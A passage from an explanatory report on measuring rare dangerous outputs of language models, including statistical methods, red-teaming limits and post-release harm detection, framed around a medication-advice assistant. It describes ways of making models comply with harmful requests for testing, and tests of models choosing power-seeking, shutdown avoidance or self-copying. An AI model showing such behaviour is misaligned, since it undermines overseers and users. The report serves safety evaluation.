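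The tester cannot tell from the usual sample that anything is wrong. The 50 errors have equal weights, so the calculated relative standard error is still about 13%. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights of the errors in a sample cannot establish that the altered model also covers errors outside it. The tester would need about 37,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the hourly advice, as many as with direct sampling.

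*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports such underestimates in measurements of how often the model Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code. In one programming task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. None of those failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and two importance-sampling estimates were only 1.3% and 1.6% of the rate from direct sampling.

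In a separate experiment, they made the alterations gradually stronger. At one setting, every estimate for 35 failure rates was within a factor of three of the direct count. At the next, stronger setting, one estimate was 283 times too low. At the milder setting, 99.1% of that estimate had come from a single piece of code, which did not appear in any of the 1,024 answers at the stronger setting.

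A tester can reduce this danger by repeating the estimate with several different alterations. If the results disagree, at least one alteration has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the alterations may miss the same error.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given question. They first sampled answers directly to find out how many risks a single answer would miss. They gave five models, which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 such requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model answered every request once at temperature 0, then 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automated grader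 classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B counts every request that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it does not show that the model usually complied. Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature or from grader errors. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose 10,000 answers were all harmless.

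The ranking of the models depended on the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with only a few answers per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers each. A buyer who compared the models using one answer per question could therefore choose the one that fails on more questions in heavy use.

### Matching direct sampling with fewer answers

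For importance sampling, Angell and colleagues made each model more likely to comply by changing its internal activity as it wrote, without retraining it. They blended the altered model with the original so that every answer the original could give remained possible. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the change and the amount of blending that they expected to give the most precise estimates.

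They then drew 1,000 answers per request from the altered model and compared the results with 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates agreed closely. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000.

The direct samples are a weak check on the rarest risks, and the comparison left out requests for which they included no harmful answer. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true risk between about 5 and 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, which no feasible number of direct samples could confirm.

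The risk of a dangerous answer can also change greatly with the wording of the question. The researchers used another model to reword 309 of the requests, each in 25 ordinary ways. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical effect, but when the researchers sampled answers directly, rewordings with high estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

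A developer who measures the risk of a dangerous answer to one carefully written ibuprofen question may learn little about the risk when a parent types "ibuprofen 12kg toddler how much". Angell and colleagues estimated this risk for many wordings and used the results to forecast the highest risk among wordings they had held back.

### Invented facts and flattery

Bad advice rarely results from a harmful request, so two smaller tests that used harmless questions are closer to the medication assistant's situation. One set of 20 questions encouraged hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. For example, one question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Another 20 encouraged sycophancy, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. In one of these, the user called nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asked whether the model agreed.

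Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the unwanted trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if it scored at least 50 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

Both traits matter for advice, since an assistant can make up a figure for the safe dose or agree with a parent who thinks that doubling the dose will bring a fever down faster. But the researchers chose questions that often lead to bad answers, because most ordinary questions have too low a risk to check by direct sampling. Their grader also looked for a general trait, whereas a dangerous dose may appear in an answer that is otherwise accurate and well sourced.

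### Splitting a rare event into less rare steps

Splitting methods divide a rare event into stages and multiply together the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before it. They don't require an altered model. If the event has four stages and an answer has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each from the one before, the probability of the event is 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 samples at each stage, 8,000 in all, the relative standard error of the estimate would be about 13% if the samples at different stages were independent.

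*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses stages of increasing severity and chooses the boundaries between them during sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a splitting method borrowed from simulations of protein molecules. The real model starts many answers and pauses after a few tokens. A program groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

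Suppose 1,000 partial answers start with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first pause, 990 look ordinary and 10 look as if they could become dangerous. The program continues with 500 from each group, copying the suspicious ones to reach that number. Each ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.99 / 500, and each suspicious one 0.01 / 500. After more pauses, the weights of the dangerous finished answers add up to the estimated risk. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but it is precise only if the groups separate risky beginnings from safe ones.

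The researchers first tested this on a very small model that writes children's stories. With one opening, about 1.2 in 100,000 stories turned toxic. The best version grouped early partial stories by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score. Its average over 40 runs was within 5% of the direct estimate, but the error in a single run was typically larger than the risk being estimated. It was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. The direct estimate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in more than a million, so small differences between methods mean little.

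For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach came closer to direct estimates than Angell and colleagues' method did. However, harmful answers occurred between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about risks near 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues also ran both methods themselves, and Angell and colleagues might have tuned their own method better.

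Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the true rate for another opening from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Weighted ensemble estimates from the same stories ranged from 28.5 to 33. Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1, and an earlier method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to steer partial answers toward the event, gave 11.3. Both had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. If pharmacists decide that another kind of advice is catastrophic, a developer could reuse weighted ensemble samples without the same loss of accuracy.

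### Training a model to find rarer events

In iterative unalignment, Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to make a chosen event common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. The training requires a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, but it doesn't require examples of the event, so the method is useful for events so rare that testers have never seen one.

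The researchers tested 319 events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, on the small models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most cases, the event was a particular word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Other events required several words or a high score from a profanity detector. For ten single-word events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates made with about 1,100 samples were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million samples.

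Yang and colleagues could check such small probabilities because they added up the target word's probability at every step of ordinary texts, whether or not the model chose that word. This method might work for a tenfold dose error if testers can list in advance the tokens that would make the dose wrong, but it would not work for advice that can be dangerous in many different wordings.

How much computing time iterative unalignment saves depends on how rare the event is. One event, three common words appearing in a given order, had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 256 samples, compared with about 29,000 for direct sampling, but took more than twice as much computing time once training was included. For another ordered set of words, with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, it took about 1/35 of the computing time overall.

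For each single-word event, training alone used 38,400 texts, and a program checked each one for the target word. If experts had to judge every answer instead, labels might matter more than computing time. At ten minutes per answer, experts would need 6,400 hours for training alone, so the method is practical only with an automated detector.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also samples from a distribution biased toward rare events, but repeatedly changes whole texts instead of training a new model. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their single-word events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

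### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Reichherzer and colleagues introduce amplify-locate-estimate, a method that uses the difference between a model before and after safety training. It reverses and exaggerates that difference until failures are common, measures the failure rate at that level, and extrapolates back to the real model. Testers have to label answers at only one level of amplification, because the probabilities of the sampled failures also show how quickly the rate changes as amplification changes.

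Suppose an assistant gives dangerous answers 10% of the time when amplified by three steps, and the slope at that point implies that each step back divides the rate by ten. The estimated rate for the real assistant, with no amplification, is then 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line all the way back to zero steps. If the last step divides the rate only by five, the true rate is 1 in 5,000.

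The tests covered security errors in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B, including failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Each measurement used about 1,000 labelled answers and a scan of unlabelled ones, and 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. In one task, importance sampling gave an estimate below 2% of the true rate, while extrapolation overestimated the rate by 31%.

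Importance sampling was sometimes inaccurate, with one estimate too low by a factor of eight and another too high by a factor of five. It was usually more accurate when the altered model reproduced nearly all the real model's failures, but testers cannot know whether it does without a large direct sample. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore calculate their main estimate and the importance sampling estimate from the same answers, and use the second to check the first.

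Amplify-locate-estimate builds on a simpler method from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. That method fits a line through failure rates at several levels of amplification. With the same number of labels, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for amplify-locate-estimate.

### From harmful requests to wrong advice

Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on medical or legal errors. Angell and colleagues mention medicine and law only as fields where people use language models. The main experiments counted errors that a program could detect.

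| Method | Access needed | Main assumption for a precise estimate | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model often produces every important form of the error | Harmful, invented or sycophantic answers, according to an automated grader |
| Weighted ensemble sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activations, or a score for partial answers | Partial answers contain signs of the coming error | Toxic stories and harmful answers, according to a classifier |
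| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a training signal | The signal covers every important form of the error | Chosen words, or text with a high profanity score |
| Amplify-locate-estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Two versions of the model, with probabilities for every possible next token | The logarithm of the error rate changes in a straight line | Insecure code, according to a parser or automatic tests |

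Harmful requests may be an unusually easy case for estimates from an altered model. A model that complies with one harmful request tends to comply with others, so weakening its tendency to refuse makes many kinds of harmful answer more common at once. Dangerous advice has more varied causes. Making the medication assistant careless with numbers might produce many tenfold doses but no wrong claims about drug interactions, and the estimate would then miss those claims, as with the hourly ibuprofen advice.

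Omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, are harder still. A partial answer that has not mentioned an urgent referral may still do so in its last sentence, so weighted ensemble sampling would have little information to use until the answer was almost finished. It could also work poorly for a misplaced decimal point, because the partial answers look the same until the model writes the number.

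Even automatic tests can count the wrong thing. In two of Reichherzer and colleagues' measurements, every security test failure in the direct count came from code that loaded a file safely but did not handle one kind of error message. None of this code was shown to do anything unsafe. An automated grader for medical advice would make subtler mistakes, and importance sampling can magnify them. In the ibuprofen example, an ordinary safe answer has a weight of about 1.1, so wrongly flagging one such answer out of 500 adds 22 times the true risk to the estimate.

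Experts can prevent this by checking the flagged answers. If the grader again catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, it would flag about 50 of the 500, nearly all of them dangerous. Experts could also read all 500. This would take about 17 hours, at ten minutes for the first answer and two for each repeat, compared with more than 18,000 hours for direct sampling. They would probably also overlook fewer errors, because one answer in ten would be dangerous instead of one in 10,000.

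The most promising first uses are therefore common questions whose answers a simple program can check, such as a child's dose or the deadline for a particular appeal. Even for these, the work must be repeated for each wording of each question. At 17 hours per wording, 1,000 wordings would take about 17,000 hours of expert time.

This chance is harder to estimate for many modern assistants because they reason at length before answering or ask the user follow-up questions. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models without such reasoning. They explain how to extend importance sampling to both cases, but the weight then has to cover every token of the reasoning, and a conversation also requires a simulated user. The weights can also become more uneven when the text is longer.

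### What outside evaluators would need

An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot sees only finished answers, which is enough for direct sampling but not for most of these methods. Weighted ensemble sampling needs the least access when it groups partial answers by the grader's score. This version does not use the model's internal activations, but the evaluator must still be able to stop an answer and have the model continue it several times from the same point. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it was usually less accurate than the version with internal access.

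The other methods require a version of the model with less safety training. AI companies usually keep such versions, as Pernice and Aranguri note. Sharing them with outsiders is risky, because anyone who can run amplify-locate-estimate also has access to the less safe version. A developer could instead let evaluators choose the questions, run the calculations on its own computers, and have independent pharmacists or lawyers label the answers. The evaluators would still need a way to check that the developer had used the same model it offers to the public.

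## Predicting risk over millions of untested questions

Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophic answer to each of the medication assistant's 1,000,000 weekly questions, but a few questions may account for most of the total risk. Suppose 200 questions each have a 45% risk of a catastrophic answer, and the other 999,800 each have a risk of 1 in 100,000. The 200 then produce about 90 of the week's 100 catastrophic answers. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has an 82% chance of including none of the 200.

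Forecasts of rare harm therefore concentrate on the highest risks. The worst-question risk is the highest question-level risk among *n* questions. A developer may also want to know the probability of at least one failure when people ask each of the *n* questions once:

P(at least one catastrophic answer) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

This probability can be high even when the risk from each question is small. If 100,000 questions each have a 1 in 100,000 risk of a catastrophic answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. For the medication assistant, at least one catastrophic answer a week is practically certain, so the formula is more useful for much rarer errors.

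### Extending a line through the ten riskiest questions

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts both quantities from a small test. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the values come from. The paper assumes the Gumbel family. In its tail, the share of values above a threshold shrinks by the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount. The logarithm of that share therefore falls in a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to higher thresholds.

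The method has four steps:

1. Draw test questions, say 1,000, from the same population as users' questions, and estimate the question-level risk *p* of each.
2. Convert each risk to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as the risk rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and match each with the share of questions that score at least that high, from about 1 in 1,000 for the highest to about 1 in 100 for the tenth. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a* × score + *b*.
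4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score there back to a risk. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* questions.

Suppose the line shows that the riskiest 1% of questions each have a risk *p* of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* at the threshold falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold cut in the share of questions divides it by 1.5. Two more cuts, to the riskiest 0.001%, give the forecast for 100,000 questions.

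| Riskiest share of questions | −ln *p* | Score | Risk at which this share starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | about 1.7% |

If the line held along the whole tail, the riskiest 0.1% of questions would account for more than 90% of the total risk. The chance of at least one catastrophic answer in 100,000 questions would be about 12%, compared with 1.7% for the worst single question. This assistant would give about 1.3 catastrophic answers per million questions, which makes it much safer than the one in the running example.

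The method takes the logarithm twice because of an analogy with training language models. When developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that power. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more questions is like searching harder for a bad answer, so the worst risk might follow a similar line. The analogy makes the method plausible, but only tests can show whether it works.

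### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all meant to draw out harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues put them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They defined a question's risk as the probability that the model being tested would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate exactly without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

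The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true worst-question risk 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test questions. Those forecasts were too low 72% of the time, probably because ordinary questions largely determine the curve's shape. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

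Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 for the line and 250 for the log-normal fit. The line did better with 1,000 test questions than with 100. With 1,000 questions, forecasts of the probability of at least one failure were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Two further tests gave better results. In the first, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each question in full 100 to 500 times and looked for a key word from the harmful instructions. Forecasts for up to 10,000 questions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But these risks were large enough to show up in a few hundred answers, which left less room for the forecasts to be wrong.

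In the second test, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100,000 different sets of instructions, some of which told it to act as a medical or legal assistant. It then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 15% on average, compared with about 30% for the log-normal fit.

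All these models date from 2024, and none of the tests measured wrong advice. The worst-question forecasts covered at most 90,000 questions, less than a tenth of the medication assistant's weekly traffic. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure covered up to 500,000, but the researchers drew these repeatedly from the same 100,000 questions on each topic. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend much further, but they could not check this without generating millions of questions.

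Medical errors would also make the first step harder. In the worked example, the ten riskiest test questions have risks between one in a million and one in 10,000. Measuring the lowest of these directly would take millions of answers to a single question. Importance sampling can reduce that number, and a developer can stop sampling questions that are clearly not among the ten riskiest. But if an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of sound answers, every question will appear to have at least a 1% risk, and the line will mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

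### New wordings of tested questions

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each test question, so they did not have to choose a harmful sentence in advance. They used the estimated risks of a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%.

They did not extend a line. If *F*(τ) is the share of test questions with a risk of at most τ, then:

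P(worst of *n* new questions has a risk above τ) = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

For example, if 1% of the test questions have a risk above one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new questions does too. The predictions closely matched the results on held-back questions at several thresholds.

The formula cannot predict a risk higher than any in the test. If no test question exceeds τ, the predicted probability is zero, even for a billion new questions. The random split also put wordings of almost every request on both sides. The result is good evidence that a developer can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar questions, but little evidence about subjects missing from the test.

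### Why a forecast can be badly wrong

A line through ten points is sensitive to each of them. In the worked example, if the estimated risk at the 1 in 1,000 mark were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%. If the estimate were 1 in 5,000, the forecast would rise to 3.9%. Using more points makes the line less sensitive to each one, but it also includes more ordinary questions, which may not follow the same line as the most dangerous ones.

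Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the sources of the forecast's errors. One is chance in which questions enter the test. With ten points, this tends to make the forecast too high even if the tail is perfectly straight, which fits the finding that only 34% of forecasts in the main test were too low. Another is that the tail may curve. If risks rise faster than the line as questions become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high.

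The most serious error occurs when the test misses a separate cluster of dangerous questions. Suppose the assistant in the worked example also receives five questions per million about combining tranylcypromine with a cough syrup that contains dextromethorphan, and wrongly approves the combination 80% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions has only a 0.5% chance of including one of these. If it includes none, the line predicts a risk of about 6.5% for the worst of a million questions, when the true figure is 80%. A better formula would not help, because the risks of questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen contain no information about this interaction.

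Real questions can cause similar underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would start with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although it covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test. A language model wrote all the questions in Jones and colleagues' main test from the same kind of instruction, so they may have been more alike than real prompts and therefore easier to forecast.

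Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks follow the line more closely. They tried this on a small model that had to keep a password secret. The test usually lacked one rare type of attack. The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell too. But an earlier version without a safeguard made the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous, raising the highest leak probability from about 11% to more than 50%. The method requires a large set of questions with known risks, including the rare dangerous kind, so it cannot protect against a danger that nobody has thought to include.

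### When users' questions change

Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and future questions come from the same population. A developer can come close to meeting this assumption by sampling recent conversations, but people's questions change. A shortage of a children's medicine may lead thousands of parents to ask about an unfamiliar substitute. People may also trust a better assistant with harder questions, and those who want harmful answers will change their wording when an attempt fails.

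A small change in the population of questions can greatly change the number of errors. If the 200 dangerous questions at the start of this section became 2,000, they would still make up only 0.2% of the week's traffic, but catastrophic answers would rise from 100 to about 910. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In the password experiment, the squared error more than quadrupled when the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the later questions contained the other types.

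A developer can limit this problem by repeating the forecast with new questions and treating fast-growing topics separately. The forecast for a new topic will still be weak until enough people have asked about it.

### Searching for rare inputs

A program can also search for the rare questions that cause a failure and correct its estimate for how it found them, instead of extrapolating from ordinary questions. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often random text would make a very small model produce a chosen token. They always took the model's most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

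The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** changed the inputs to make the chosen token more likely, then reweighted the results. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, and the other changed one token at a time in a guided random walk.
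- **Extrapolation from internal activity** needed no example of the rare output. One version split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turned about 65,000 observations into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but Wu and Hilton point out that a search can fail completely when the triggering inputs are too hard to find. They hope that methods based on internal activity will eventually work in such cases. Their tests also differ from parents asking for advice, because the inputs were random strings of tokens and the event was a single token, while a dangerous answer can take many forms.

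### Judging an estimate of a tiny probability

Ordinary squared error is a poor measure for comparing the accuracy of these methods. If the true probability is one in 10 million, estimates of zero and one in a million both have a tiny squared error, although the first rules out the danger and the second is ten times too high.

Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio between the true probability *p* and the estimate *e*:

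penalty = *p*/*e* − ln(*p*/*e*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Searches that find no failure often return an estimate of zero, which gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer would not have those probabilities in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more flexible penalty:

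penalty = ∫ (*t* − *p*) × (*t* + ε)^−α d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *e*

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. At 1.5 the two count about equally, and higher values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is Wu and Hilton's. It is also a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe.

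The choice of α can change which method looks best. With α at 1.5, the paper's own splitting method beat the extrapolation from recombined activity on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, the extrapolation did better because its estimates were usually too high. A developer screening for lethal advice might prefer overestimates, but one with few experts to investigate alarms might not. The reference probabilities used to judge the methods are also uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

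### Models that outsiders can only question

Most users and many independent evaluators see only a commercial model's answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a splitting method that needs only these answers. A program picks a random point in a mathematical space and uses a small open model's vocabulary to turn that point into a 40-token prompt. Because the program follows fixed rules, every possible prompt has a definite probability.

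The program sends up to 1,000 such prompts to the model and scores the severity of each response. If too few responses are severe enough, it keeps the worst 10%, makes small changes to the points behind them, and accepts only changes whose responses are at least as severe as the current cutoff. Each round reaches an event about ten times rarer, and the program multiplies the stages' probabilities to get its estimate.

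The researchers measured how often models wrote far too much or repeated themselves. From 1,900 queries, they estimated that GPT-5.4 generated at least 20,000 tokens for 1.3% of prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was about 1 in 3,000 prompts, from 3,700 queries. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

These percentages do not measure failure rates in ordinary use, because people do not write prompts this way. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different small model to create the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but a medical version would need a program that produces realistic questions with known probabilities. It would also need a severity score that rises in steps, such as the ratio of the recommended dose to the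 correct dose, because a label of safe or catastrophic could not guide the search.

### Why red-teaming gives no rate by itself

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. If pharmacists try 1,000 difficult questions and get 50 catastrophic answers, the 5% failure rate reflects their skill at finding weak points. They could get the same rate from an assistant that fails on one in 100 ordinary questions or one in a million.

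Wu and Hilton explain that a red-teaming method can be used to estimate an error rate if the tester can calculate how much more often the method selects each input than ordinary users would. Suppose a program chooses the question about tranylcypromine and cough syrup 1% of the time, while users ask it five times per million questions. Each dangerous answer to that question then has a weight of 0.000005 / 0.01, or 0.0005. If the program asks 1,000 questions, including this one ten times, and eight of those ten answers are dangerous, the question adds an estimated 8 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or four in a million, to the error rate.

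Pharmacists who invent questions cannot supply such probabilities. They may think of one interaction because they saw it last week and never think of another. Automated searches that keep changing a prompt until it causes a failure have a similar problem, because the program may have no way to calculate how likely it was to produce that prompt. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss common ones by trying the wrong prompts.

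A developer can still estimate how often a known error occurs. After the pharmacists find the tranylcypromine error, the developer can count the questions real users ask about that combination each week and test a random sample of them. Multiplying the weekly count by the share answered wrongly gives an estimate of the errors per week. Adding these estimates for every known error gives a minimum for the total rate, since the sum leaves out errors nobody has found.

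## Detecting harm after release

All the methods so far count errors that someone can recognise in an answer, but some harm depends on who follows the answer. For example, a standard dose of ibuprofen can harm someone who has kidney disease but did not mention it, and only their later health can reveal that harm.

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, a man asked ChatGPT whether he should go to hospital for odd twinges and tenderness in his groin. The chatbot linked the tenderness to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems and called it "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a life-threatening emergency. Tenderness in the groin usually has a harmless cause, so a rater who saw only this exchange might have accepted the reply. The complaint gives only the plaintiff's side.

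### How a vaccine's rare harm came to light

Drug regulators have long had to look for harm after approval, because trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. They collect voluntary reports from doctors and patients, compare the number of reports with the number of cases expected without the drug, search linked health records, and run follow-up studies. Investigators used all four methods to study RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants.

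The FDA approved the vaccine RotaShield in August 1998. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on a placebo had developed intussusception, a folding of the bowel into itself that can be fatal without treatment. A difference this small could easily have arisen by chance. By July 1999, the US system for voluntarily reporting problems after vaccination had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants.

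To interpret the reports, investigators needed to know how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine. In New York State, about 51 in 100,000 infants a year had gone to hospital with intussusception before the vaccine existed. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so the number of cases expected by chance in the week after a dose was:

1,500,000 × (51 / 100,000) / 52 ≈ 15

Only 11 of the reported cases occurred within that week, fewer than would be expected by chance alone. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and most of the reported cases occurred within days of the first dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, therefore recommended suspending vaccination while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

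Two studies published in 2001 measured the risk. One compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 similar infants without it, and found that the risk was about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The other used the linked records of 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and estimated one extra case for every 11,073 vaccinated children.

That is close to the medication assistant's error rate of 1 in 10,000, but RotaShield's harm was unusually easy to detect. Only about one infant in 100,000 develops intussusception in a given week, so one extra case in 10,000 stands out. Heart attacks caused by bad advice would be much harder to distinguish from the many that happen anyway.

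### Why five reports say little about the rate

Suppose 100 users of the medication assistant suffer harm and 5% of them report it. The developer receives five reports but does not know the reporting rate. Five reports could mean 25 harmed users if 20% report harm, or 500 if 1% do.

Chance widens the range further, because five reports are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of reports from 1.6 to 11.7. If between 1% and 20% of harmed people report the harm, the number harmed could be anywhere from 8 to about 1,170. To turn this range into a rate, the developer also needs to know how many people received the advice.

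For drugs, it is typical for about 5% of harmful reactions to be reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The share reported could be lower for AI advice, because a doctor usually knows which drugs a patient takes but may not know that the patient consulted a chatbot. The share can also change suddenly. If news of a lawsuit raised it from 5% to 15%, reports would triple even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

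Drug-safety specialists can partly work around a missing count of users by comparing reports with one another. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction) / (same share for all other drugs)

If 10% of reports about the medication assistant concerned kidney injury, compared with 2% of reports about other chatbots, the ratio would be 5, which would be a good reason to investigate the assistant's advice on painkillers. But the ratio would also rise if people stopped reporting other problems with the assistant. Calculating it also requires a large shared database of reports, which does not exist for AI advice.

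| Method | What it needs | What AI advice usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Someone who suspects what caused the injury | A visible connection between the injury and the answer, and often a copy of the answer |
| Reported against expected cases | The number of people exposed and the normal rate of the injury | A public count of people who received a particular kind of advice |
| Linked health records | Dated records of exposure and outcome for the same person | A shared identifier for the user's conversations and medical record |
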